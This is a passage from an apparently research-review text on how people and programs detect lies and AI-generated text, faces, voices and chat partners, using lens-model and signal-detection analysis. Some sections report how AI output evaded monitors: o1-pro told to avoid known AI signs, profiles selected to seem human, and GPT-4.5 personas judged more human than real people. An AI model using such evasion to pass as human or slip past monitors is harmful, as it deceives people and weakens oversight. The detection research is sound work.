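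The fourth analysis put numbers into the lens equation. Combinations of cues predicted lying with an average R_D of 0.36, in 59 samples, and predicted the verdicts with an average R_P of 0.63, in 30 samples. Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy correlation of 0.21 from the earlier work of Bond and DePaulo and solved for G:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that lies are hard to detect mainly because the cues are weak. For comparison, they cited a review of 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, in which R_D and G both averaged 0.80. By these figures, people who judge lies weight their cues better than people who judge other things, but their cues are much weaker.

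### How firm the match is

The 0.93 was calculated rather than measured directly, and it is sensitive to the inputs. Hartwig and Bond note that if C is between 0.02 and 0.06, as is usual in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. A C of 0.15 would lower it to about 0.45. Using the median values of R_D and R_P (0.46 and 0.61) instead of the weighted averages gives a G of 0.75, even with C at zero. The accuracy figure, R_D and R_P also don't strictly belong in one equation, because Bond and DePaulo scaled the accuracy figure by differences among judges, while R_D and R_P describe differences among speakers.

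The claim that people rarely use the wrong cues therefore rests mostly on the correlations of 0.59 and 0.72, which are substantial but still allow many mistakes. The claim that the cues are weak is better supported. With R_D at 0.36 and R_P at 0.63, a perfect G would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23, or to 0.27 if C is 0.06. Even a judge who applied the best weights with complete consistency would reach only 0.36 from the measured cues.

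### The cues people name and the cues they use

Hartwig and Bond argue that people don't know how they judge whether someone is lying. This would explain why people's judgments match the valid cues to some extent, even though people everywhere name averted gaze, a useless cue, as the sign of a liar. Averted gaze had a weaker connection with the verdicts than 30 of the other cues did, and fidgeting had almost none. Judges relied more on whether a statement was plausible and whether the speaker sounded uncertain or indifferent, which survey respondents seldom mention.

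The stereotypical signs of lying may still influence judges. Most of the strongest cues are overall impressions, and Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that nobody has worked out which behaviors produce them. Gaze and fidgeting may contribute to an impression of uncertainty even if each has little effect by itself. In 12 samples where speakers acted out the typical nonverbal signs of lying, the correlation with being judged deceptive was 0.38, so these signs evidently do sway judges when performed together. Weird behavior also aroused suspicion, with a correlation of 0.29.

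More recent evidence supports the idea that people's stated beliefs about lying are a poor guide to how well they detect it. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people whether each of 17 features of speech is more common in lies or in truths. On average, participants were right about only five or six. They then judged four true and four false statements. Those who had been right about more features gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at rating false ones (0.01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", neither correlation was statistically significant. However, eight statements are too few to measure a person's skill reliably, and that alone would hide much of a real relationship.

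### Uninformative cues and reversed cues

A wrong cue may be unrelated to lying, or it may be reversed, meaning that it is more common among honest people. As with a monitor's template, only reversed cues can make a judge reliably less accurate than chance.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, uses this distinction to challenge two experiments by Marielle Stel and colleagues, in which distrustful participants rated truth tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one and 2.09 in the other. Stel and colleagues blamed false beliefs about cues such as gaze, blinking and posture. Levine objects that these cues are mostly uninformative, so relying on them more heavily could not produce such a large reversal. He suspects that the speakers were unusual. Hartwig and Bond likewise found no cue that judges clearly took to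 mean the opposite of what it indicated.

Some stated beliefs do seem to be reversed, though. About 60 percent of the participants in the study by Bogaard and colleagues thought that liars correct themselves more often, and about half thought that liars tell their stories in a less orderly way. According to the earlier research that Bogaard and colleagues used as their standard, truth tellers do both more often than liars. People may not act on these beliefs when they judge whether someone is lying.

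A cue that is uninformative on average can still badly mislead judges about particular people. Levine argues that judges respond to a speaker's whole demeanor more than to single behaviors. Some speakers are "matched": they look honest when they are honest and dishonest when they lie. Others are mismatched, such as smooth liars and awkward honest people, and judges consistently get them wrong. Suppose judges were right about 80 percent of the time with matched speakers and 20 percent with mismatched ones, and 57 percent of speakers were matched. Overall accuracy would be 54 percent. (Only the 54 percent is a real figure.) An average barely above chance could therefore hide a large group of speakers on whom judges do far worse than guessing. Lens-model averages could hide the same problem, because a cue that points one way for some speakers and the other way for others can have an average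 validity near zero.

### Lies outside the laboratory

Most of the participants in these experiments were students who lied because a researcher told them to and who had little to lose. Bond and DePaulo reply to this common criticism that researchers have also studied lies told by murderers, to lovers and during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy stayed within a few points of 50 percent.

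They caution that the judges had to decide on the spot, without gathering more information or knowing what the speaker stood to gain. The experimenters also compelled everyone to lie, including people who seldom do. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, and they may never suspect one at all. Levine points out that participants in psychology experiments, who have not been asked to look for a lie, almost never notice when a fellow participant is really one of the researcher's assistants, so accuracy in that situation is close to zero.

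Meta-analysis of laboratory lies can't show how strong the cues would be under different questioning. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all the suspects had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the suspects' fingerprints were on the briefcase, both liars and truth tellers gave plausible explanations. When the interviewer instead asked whether they had touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied being near it, which created a valid cue that the first approach had not. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend better interviewing over teaching people which signs to look for, which has produced little or no improvement.

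### Testing other monitors in the same way

The lens model suggests that when a monitor, human or automated, performs poorly, researchers should check whether valid cues exist before blaming the template. To do this, a researcher takes a set of outputs whose true status is known and measures as many of their features as possible. The researcher then finds the feature weights that best predict true status in one part of the set and tests them on the rest, because testing them on the same outputs would exaggerate R_D.

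If the features predict well and the monitor does not, the monitor failed to use evidence that was available. G then shows whether it weighted the wrong features, and a low R_P suggests that its verdicts are inconsistent or that it relies on something the researcher has not measured. If the features predict poorly, the template may still be bad, but correcting its weights on those features will not help much. A low R_D is weaker evidence than a high one, because other features might predict better.

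As with hit rates, the researcher needs separate figures for each kind of output, because pooling them can make a feature look useless when it points in opposite directions for two kinds.

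## Experiments with people judging texts and faces

The lens model is easier to apply to machine authorship than to lying, because researchers know who wrote every text and can count many of its features by computer. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, used a similar analysis to study the short online profiles people use to find work, rent out a room or meet a partner. Their six experiments involved 4,600 participants and 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, half of the profiles were real and came from Guru, Airbnb and OkCupid. The other half were generated by GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models that the researchers had trained further on profiles from the same sites.

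Participants identified the source correctly 51.7 percent of the time. Neither a bonus for accurate answers nor feedback after each profile improved their accuracy.

### Valid and reversed cues in online profiles

The participants agreed with each other a little more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some ideas about AI writing that did not make them more accurate. When the researchers asked for reasons, 40 percent of the explanations mentioned content such as family and life experiences, which many participants took as a sign of a human author. Grammar came up in 28 percent, but some participants blamed mistakes on a poor AI system and others on human fallibility.

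Because people often don't know how they reach a judgment, Jakesch and colleagues also inferred the cues from participants' verdicts. They fitted two statistical models that used the same features of a profile, one to predict whether participants would suspect AI and the other to predict whether AI had written it. A separate group of 1,300 people labeled the profiles for nonsense, repetition and grammatical problems, which a program could not measure reliably. The table gives the odds ratios for some of the features. A ratio above 1 means that suspicion, or AI authorship, was more likely when the feature was present, and a ratio below 1 means that it was less likely.

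| Feature of the profile | Participants suspected AI | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Nonsense and repetition were valid cues. First-person pronouns and family words made participants think the author was human, but they were about equally common in both kinds of profile. Four cues were reversed. Participants were more suspicious of grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words, which all pointed to a human author, and less suspicious of contractions, which pointed slightly to AI. Research on lying found hardly any reversed cues in people's verdicts, so these profiles are a clearer example of a mismatched template.

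The mismatch explains only part of the failure. Jakesch and colleagues calculated that anyone who had relied only on the labels for nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8 percent of the time, which is better but still poor. A reader could do better by also using rare word pairs, which were informative, but might do worse without the labels, each of which pooled the opinions of two or three people. The model of participants' cues correctly predicted only 57.6 percent of their verdicts, so individual answers mostly reflected inconsistency or something the researchers had not measured.

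Three further experiments tested whether the cues influence people's judgments. The researchers generated more profiles and selected those that their models of participants' judgments rated as most human. New participants judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of human-written profiles and 51.6 percent of ordinary AI profiles. If every profile not judged human counts as flagged, d' for the selected profiles was about −0.36. The language models that wrote the profiles were the same as before, so selection alone made their profiles more likely to be judged human than those written by people. In two of the three experiments, though, a language model trained on earlier judgments did at least part of the selecting, so the named cues may not fully explain the result.

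### Readers who work with AI text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether readers could recognize longer texts written by assistants from 2024. Each of its five experiments used 60 nonfiction articles in English. Thirty came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other 30 to match their titles and subtitles. Freelancers labeled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They never learned which articles they had labeled incorrectly.

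In the first experiment, the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four non-experts, who seldom or never used language models for writing, flagged 56.7 percent of the AI articles and 51.7 percent of the human ones, for a d' of about 0.13. Five experts, who often used language models for writing, flagged 92.7 percent of the AI articles and 4.0 percent of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.2. The non-experts were almost as confident, with an average confidence rating of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. The non-experts treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and they expected human authors to make fewer grammatical mistakes, but human authors made more. The experts knew which words assistants overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

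This comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. Russell and colleagues started with five readers and noticed that the only one with near-perfect results edited AI text every day. They then tried out ten more people with similar backgrounds. Only four of them both passed a short trial on difficult articles and correctly labeled at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first experiment. The experts scored high in that experiment partly because they were chosen for their scores in it. Six of the ten failed, so frequent use of language models does not make everyone an expert.

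The remaining experiments were a fairer test because they used new articles. For the last one, the researchers instructed OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that the experts had described. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each monitor caught, with false alarms in parentheses.

| Monitor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known signs |
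|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 90.0 (10.0) | 86.7 (10.0) |
| Annotator 3 | 86.7 (6.7) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 16.7 (0) | 0 (3.3) |
| Pangram | 100 (0) | 100 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 90.0 (6.7) |
| GPTZero | 100 (0) | 96.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 76.7 (0) | 46.7 (3.3) |
| Binoculars | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 60.0 (6.7) | 73.3 (0) | 6.7 (0) |
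| GPT-4o with the experts' guide | 100 (10.0) | 100 (13.3) | 100 (16.7) | 86.7 (6.7) | 3.3 (3.3) |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, so the total variation distance between the human and AI articles must have been close to its maximum of 1. Individual experts' errors were therefore not due to a lack of evidence.

### Two experts with mismatched templates

Annotator 3 recognized nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as machine-written, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none of those in the last experiment. Annotator 3 took contractions, slang and informal words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and the o1-pro articles contained more of these. Annotator 3 did not mention formality in the explanations for the second and third experiments, but did in two-thirds of those for o1-pro.

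Annotator 3's false-alarm rate never rose above 6.7 percent, so the pattern resembles the earlier worked example, in which the threshold stayed the same and the AI outputs moved to the other side of it. False-alarm rates this close to zero cannot rule out that the annotator also became more reluctant to flag articles. But each of the other four experts caught at least 86 percent of the same articles, so the articles contained detectable signs of AI writing and Annotator 3 was giving weight to the wrong features.

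Annotator 2 had trouble with Claude's articles, catching 80 percent of them and wrongly flagging 30 percent of the human ones (a d' of about 1.4). Russell and colleagues point out that this reader relied heavily on known AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, which overuses different words. Three other experts had not used Claude either but caught at least 96.7 percent of its articles, so unfamiliarity with a model hurts detection most when a reader looks for few cues besides vocabulary.

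That explanation accounts for the misses but not for the nine false alarms, because Claude did not write any of the human articles. Perhaps Annotator 2 found few of the familiar words and began flagging articles on weaker evidence, or perhaps the new human articles happened to contain more of the suspicious words. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31 percent of their explanations, usually because the article's author had used a word like "delve".

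The majority vote hid both failures. In the last experiment, Annotator 3 labeled every AI article as human, so the majority was correct only when at least three of the other four experts recognized the article. Individually, those four caught between 86.7 and 100 percent of the AI articles. The majority caught all 30, compared with the roughly 97 percent expected if the four had made their mistakes independently.

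Voting worked because the experts looked for different things. Only Annotator 1 noticed the characteristic names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. Annotator 5 checked whether quotations sounded natural. The vote was wrong only once, on an o1-pro article missed by all three of the experts who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure.

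### Comparison with automated detectors

Pangram, a commercial detector, was the only program that matched the experts' vote, and only in a version its developers had trained on disguised AI text. That version caught 99.3 percent of the AI articles overall and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the human ones. In the last experiment, GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed more than half of the AI articles, and Binoculars, an open-source detector, missed all but two.

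Russell and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge the articles, using a guide compiled from the experts' notes. It did well until the last experiment, when it caught 1 article out of 30. The o1-pro model had received the same guide as a list of things to avoid, so a monitor using the guide relied on cues that were gone. The experts also used cues they had not written down, such as that these articles gave people titles like "Dr." much more often than human journalists do.

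The weak results for language models as judges are out of date. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the leading models of December 2026 can recognize AI text about as well as Pangram when simply asked who wrote it.

### Small panels and forced choices

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans*, also looked for the upper limit of human ability. Their 19 annotators, all researchers or practitioners who worked with language models, judged almost 9,000 examples in nine languages and were right 87.6 percent of the time on average. The annotators observed that human-written texts contained more concrete details, such as names, dates and figures, and varied more in length and structure.

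A panel like this can prove that texts contain usable evidence, since one consistently correct reader is enough. Its results are weak evidence of how many people could find that evidence. A single annotator judged most of the collections, so a result for "Arabic news" or "Hindi news" may reflect one person's skill as much as the difficulty of the material.

Most of the tasks were also forced choices, in which the annotator saw one human text and one AI text and had to say which was which. This suits research on sensitivity, because the reader only has to rank the two texts and doesn't need a criterion. Accuracy then equals the AUC. But an editor or teacher usually faces one text and doesn't know whether any of the day's texts are machine-written. If scores follow bell curves, a reader who is right about 90 percent of pairs has a d' of 1.8 and would be right about only 82 percent of single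 texts, even when half of them come from AI. In practice, the difference can be larger. One annotator was right about every pair of Russian news stories, while accuracy on single Russian academic summaries was 80 percent, although the kind of text differed too.

Accuracy was lowest on single Arabic tweets, at 50.1 percent. On tweets in Levantine dialect, the annotator did worse than chance, flagging 31 percent of the human tweets but only 15 percent of those by GPT-4o (d' of about −0.5). This could be partly chance, since there was only one annotator and a limited number of tweets in each dialect, but it is also consistent with the annotator having a wrong idea of what machine-written dialect looks like.

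Reviews that cover more studies suggest that people are worse at recognizing AI output. *Is it Cake or is it AI* (Ramos, 2026) collected 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people judged text, images or voices. Of the 34 accuracy estimates in these studies, Ramos found only eight clearly above 50 percent, two of them for text. For personal statements, manuscripts and essays, the average was 58 percent.

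But Ramos's method makes success hard to establish, because it treats the number of readers as the sample size, no matter how many texts each of them judged. In one of the studies, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program recognized AI-generated personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score would not count as clearly better than guessing. The review is therefore better evidence that most people do poorly than that nobody can do well.

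### Whether feedback corrects a template

Feedback made no difference in the experiment with online profiles, but it improved accuracy in a later one with longer exposure to a single assistant. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 native speakers of Czech 17 pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage was the human author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1 percent correct (d' of about 0.55), compared with 55.4 percent (d' of about 0.19) for those who were not told. Only the group with feedback improved during the session.

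Without feedback, people were more likely to be right when the AI passage was more static and formal than the human one, and more likely to be wrong when it was livelier. They also tended to assume that a person had written the passage that was easier to read. Their odds of being right were almost eight times as high when the human passage was easier to read as when the AI passage was. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high, so these participants seem to have relied on readability less, though they still used it.

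Participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below 50 percent at the top of the confidence scale. Several of them were wrong so consistently that they must have been noticing a real difference and interpreting it backward. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern, presumably because they soon abandoned strategies that kept failing.

The reason feedback worked here but not with the profiles is uncertain. The Czech readers could compare two passages side by side, which makes differences easier to spot. The machine-written passages also came from an assistant, while the profiles came from a model trained on genuine profiles, so the Czech readers may have had more differences to learn.

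Ordinary experience may not correct a template in this way. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which teachers judged essays by people learning English. Experienced teachers did slightly better than beginners when the essays were good, but they could not tell who had written the weak ones. The experimenters thought the teachers knew the usual patterns of AI writing but did not realize that an AI system might write below its ability.

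### Synthetic faces

People sometimes do worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that participants judged some AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real people. The researchers called this effect AI hyperrealism. The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of programs in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training continues until the generated images are hard to tell from the real ones.

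Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, summarize Miller and colleagues' explanation. Psychologists often represent faces as points in a space, with the average face in the middle and distinctive faces farther out. Real faces cluster around the middle, and training a GAN strengthens this tendency, so its faces are more average than real ones. People find average faces more familiar and apparently take this familiarity as a sign that a face is real. If so, averageness misleads them, because it is more typical of GAN faces.

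Gray and colleagues found the effect again with StyleGAN3, a newer GAN. Two groups of people with ordinary ability recognized only 30 and 31 percent of the synthetic faces, with a d' of about −0.5. They also did worse than chance when shown a real and a synthetic face together and asked to pick the synthetic one, so a general reluctance to call faces fake cannot explain the effect.

Two experiments with faces from other sources did not find hyperrealism. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing random noise. The 172 participants saw Black, East Asian, South Asian and white faces for less than three seconds each. They judged 74 percent of the real faces and 43 percent of the synthetic ones to be real, and their average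 d' was 0.85. They also thought the synthetic faces would stand out more in a crowd than the real ones, which contradicts the averageness account.

The variety of the faces may not have been decisive. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) used only white faces, on which people had made the most mistakes in earlier research. Its 54 participants correctly classified about 65 percent of both the real and the synthetic faces. In a separate memory test, they remembered the synthetic faces better than the real ones, although Miller and colleagues had found GAN faces less memorable. However, the real photographs came from a research database and the synthetic ones from a commercial website, so differences in how the images looked could have helped participants tell them apart. Two-thirds of the participants said they had judged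 by skin texture and other surface details.

These results suggest that hyperrealism depends on how a particular generator's faces differ from real ones, and does not simply increase as generators improve. But each experiment used only one generator and its own photographs and participants, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

### Training people to spot synthetic faces

Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Each had scored at least two standard deviations above average on at least three face tests. Without training, super-recognizers had a d' of 0.02 on single faces, which is about chance. Ordinary participants did worse.

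Other participants from both groups first trained for about five minutes. They saw examples of common defects, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practiced on ten faces with feedback. The table gives the average d' with and without training. For ordinary participants without training, it includes only those recruited in the same way as the trained ones.

| Group and task | Without training | With training |
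|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, single faces | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants, single faces | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, pairs | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary participants, pairs | −0.32 | −0.09 |

Training helped both groups by a similar amount, but it raised ordinary participants only to chance accuracy. They seem to have stopped trusting a cue that misled them without finding a reliable one to replace it. Gray and colleagues argue that super-recognizers must use something other than defects, because people who already looked for defects should have gained less from learning about them, but what they use instead is unknown.

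The method depends on a generator that leaves visible defects, and training made people less accurate on a few of the faces. Training can also change how readily people call a face fake without improving their ability to tell fake faces from real ones. Ivory and colleagues mention programs that mainly made people more skeptical of all faces. In the experiments by Gray and colleagues, training made participants readier to call a face fake, but their improvement on pairs shows that they also became better at telling real and fake faces apart.

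### Cloned voices

Synthetic voices can sound as real as human ones, but on average they have not yet sounded more real. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used commercial software to create generic voices, which imitated no one in particular, and to clone specific speakers from about four minutes of their speech. Listeners judged 41 percent of the generic voices to be human, compared with 81 percent of the real recordings. In a second experiment, they judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real recordings to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

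The real recordings were the same in both experiments. Listeners mistook 19 percent of them for AI when the AI voices were generic and 38 percent when the AI voices were convincing clones, probably because listeners began to doubt their impressions. A third group, which heard all three kinds together, judged 72 percent of the real recordings and 70 percent of the clones to be human.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and chose human ones without stumbles or hesitations. This made the comparison fair but removed some of the irregularities of normal speech, which listeners might otherwise have used as cues. Ivory and colleagues reused the cloned and real recordings and report that participants who said they listened for breathing were slightly more accurate. This may well be a coincidence, since the breaths had been edited out.

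The participants in that experiment judged both faces and voices, and their d' for voices averaged only 0.20. Skill with faces was hardly related to skill with voices, although scores so close to guessing would make any shared ability hard to detect. But people who felt sure about faces generally felt sure about voices too. With voices, participants were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong.

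## Experiments with people judging conversation partners

Someone judging a text, picture or recording has only the evidence it contains, but someone in a conversation can ask for more. A judge who suspects a program can choose a question that programs tend to answer badly, notice how long the reply takes and follow up on anything odd. The judge's questions therefore affect how much evidence there is. If people and programs give much the same answers to "What did you do today?", a judge who asks only that will do badly even with a perfect template of machine output.

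Anyone who studies the conversation afterward is limited to the questions the original judge asked. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, gives automated judges 557 pairs of chats from an earlier experiment. If a program gets a pair wrong, it may have weighted the wrong features, or the human judge may have asked nothing revealing.

### Two-party and three-party tests

In the two-party form of the Turing test, the judge chats with one hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or an AI system. In the three-party form, which is closer to Turing's own game, the judge chats with a person and an AI system at the same time and picks the human. Because the judge must pick one of the two, a general readiness to suspect AI can't affect the choice, as with pairs of texts. But the AI system's success depends partly on the person, because a dull or evasive human partner is easier to beat.

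*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analyzed 4,730 two-party games from a public website, where visitors questioned a hidden partner for up to five minutes. The most successful version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passed as human in 49.7 percent of its games. Real people passed in 66 percent of theirs, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from 1966, passed in 22 percent. GPT-4's success depended heavily on its instructions, and other versions passed as rarely as 6 percent of the time.

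In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated the test under controlled conditions with 402 paid judges, who each questioned one partner. GPT-4 passed in 54 percent of games, people passed in 67 percent, and ELIZA again passed in 22 percent.

The paper's title overstates these results. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50 percent, the rate they expected from guessing. But judges who guess should pass people and GPT-4 equally often, and these judges passed people significantly more often. They judged 46 percent of the GPT-4 partners and 33 percent of the people to be machines, so they could distinguish the two, but poorly (d' was about 0.34, compared with about 1.2 for ELIZA).

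People had done better in an earlier public game with over 1.5 million players, although its chats lasted only two minutes. Players were right in 60 percent of games against a bot, according to *Who are you?* (2026), and in 73 percent of games against a person, according to Jones and Bergen. These two rates give a d' of about 0.87. The game used several bots, and when Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one bot's instructions, GPT-4 passed as human only 21 percent of the time. Players probably did better because the bots were easier to spot.

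### The reasons judges gave

Judges mostly explained their verdicts by style. In the 2024 experiment, 43 percent of them cited spelling, grammar, tone and the like, 24 percent cited personality or emotion, and 10 percent cited knowledge or reasoning. (The two people who sorted these explanations into finer categories agreed only about half the time, so small differences mean little.)

Different judges read the same cue in opposite ways. In 2023, some judges suspected a partner of being an AI system because it was too formal, and others because it was too informal. Grammar also raised suspicion, either because it was too good or because it was unconvincingly bad. One judge in 2024 was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another was just as certain that a real person was an AI system, partly because the replies took so long. Jones and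 Bergen had added delays to the AI systems' replies. The 2023 judges cited slowness as a human trait about equally often for people and for AI systems, so it did not help them tell the two apart.

An informal tone misled judges. In 2023, they often mentioned slang or abbreviations when they mistook an AI system for a person, but rarely when they correctly identified a person. The more successful AI partners had instructions to write casually, so slang had become more typical of them than of people. A plausible life story was a better cue. Judges often cited it for real people but not for AI systems.

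Spelling errors also seem to have misled judges. Jones and Bergen made three small comparisons between versions of an AI partner that differed only in how many errors they were instructed to make. Each time, the version instructed to make more errors passed as human more often, by 4, 15 and 27 percentage points. The smallest difference could easily be chance, and the largest involves a version tested in only 16 games.

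ELIZA benefited from being primitive. In 2023 it passed as human more often than every version of GPT-3.5 and several of GPT-4. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI system, and it lacked the wordiness and eagerness to help that people associate with assistants. But judges still identified it as a machine in 78 percent of games.

As part of its disguise, GPT-4 also had instructions in 2024 not to seem very knowledgeable. Judges who tested logic or mathematics were still right in 78 percent of games, and those who asked about human experiences were right in 75 percent. Judges chose their own questions, so these figures may be partly due to more skilled judges choosing better questions.

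### A persona that beat real people

Jones and Bergen released their three-party experiment in 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, 284 participants each played eight five-minute rounds, as judge or as hidden partner, and judges saw their two chats side by side. The AI partners included ELIZA and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The experiment used two versions of GPT-4.5, one with a persona (a character to play) and one without.

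Judges recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 42.1 percent of rounds when it had no persona and in 75.5 percent when it had one. With the persona, judges therefore identified the real person in only 24.5 percent of rounds, a d' of about −0.98.

The result was so far below chance that the chats must have contained evidence of which partner was the machine. If the two chats in a round count as independent, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.3 by the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the persona changed only how the model presented itself. That change alone turned the judges' weak preference for the real person into a strong preference for the machine.

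Judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. The most accurate judges said something strange or tried to make the partner abandon its instructions. When judges explained their verdicts, they again cited style most often. Fewer mentioned what a partner did not know, but verdicts that treated a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human were among the more accurate.

A likely reason is that a language model can supply far more information than any one person, and its answers tend to show this. The judge who thought in 1991 that no human could know so much about Shakespeare was applying much the same rule, but it failed because the programs of the time contained very little information. The rule would also fail with a model whose answers convincingly imitated ignorance. The evidence for the rule is only a correlation, based on reasons that judges gave after they had decided.

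Newer models have passed in other languages. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a Finnish-language test in which judges sent written questions to a person and the model, though only 36 participants completed it. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones concludes that people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

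### GPT-4, GPT-5 and an outdated cue

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured the evidence available to judges separately from how judges used it. Each of 3,824 people judged written answers without chatting with anyone. They read a short story about a social situation, such as a deception or a misunderstanding, and then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-4 or its successor GPT-5. Some judges had to pick out the AI answer and others the human one. Every answer was correct, so judges could not use mistakes about the story's meaning to tell them apart. The models also judged answers from their own generation. The table gives each group's d'.

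| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Same GPT model, find the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| Same GPT model, find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues did not adjust these figures for the advantage of seeing two answers together, so they are not directly comparable with the others in this section. Dividing by √2 makes the adjustment and turns 1.36 into 0.96. The criterion also differs here, because it measures a preference for the first answer (negative values) or the second (positive values). People judging GPT-4's answers showed no reliable preference. As a judge, GPT-4 favored the first answer (−0.72 when the task was to find the AI and −0.37 when it was to find the human), and GPT-5 had almost no preference when the task was to find the AI (0.02).

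To measure the evidence, Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors. It identified the source in 98.3 percent of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5 percent of those with GPT-5. They then fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices and measured how well the judges' template fits by calculating the cosine between the two sets of weights. For human judges, the cosine fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they looked for the AI answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human one.

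GPT-4's answers had been much longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not. Dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors now distinguished the AI answers, but judges still gave substantial weight to length. Among judges looking for the AI answer, those who used chatbots at least a few times a week did not make this mistake and were more accurate. This suggests that the others were relying on an outdated template for AI answers.

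A rough calculation separates the effect of the outdated template from that of weaker evidence. The drop in the statistical model's accuracy, converted to d', amounts to a 32 percent loss of evidence. If people's d' is proportional to the evidence times the cosine, it should have fallen by 46 percent when they looked for the AI answer and by 66 percent when they looked for the human one. It actually fell by 43 and 75 percent. Weaker evidence therefore accounted for more of the decline in the first task, and the outdated template accounted for more in the second. The features are correlated and the weights are only estimates, so the close agreement is partly luck.

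GPT-4's template changed with the question. It treated long answers as machine-made when the task was to find the AI, but as human when the task was to find the human, which explains the negative d'. GPT-5 weighted the features almost perfectly in both tasks, with a cosine of 0.92, but it was worse than people at describing how it had used them.

### Undisclosed AI teammates

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who, unlike judges in a Turing test, did not know to look for an AI system. The 786 participants worked in 471 groups of three, and each group held a ten-minute text chat about one of three tasks: ranking equipment for survival after a plane crash in winter, deciding how a driverless car should act in an emergency, or plotting a film. Up to two members of each group were AI agents,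 which had ordinary names and were either supportive or argumentative. Participants had to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure", but only after the chat had ended.

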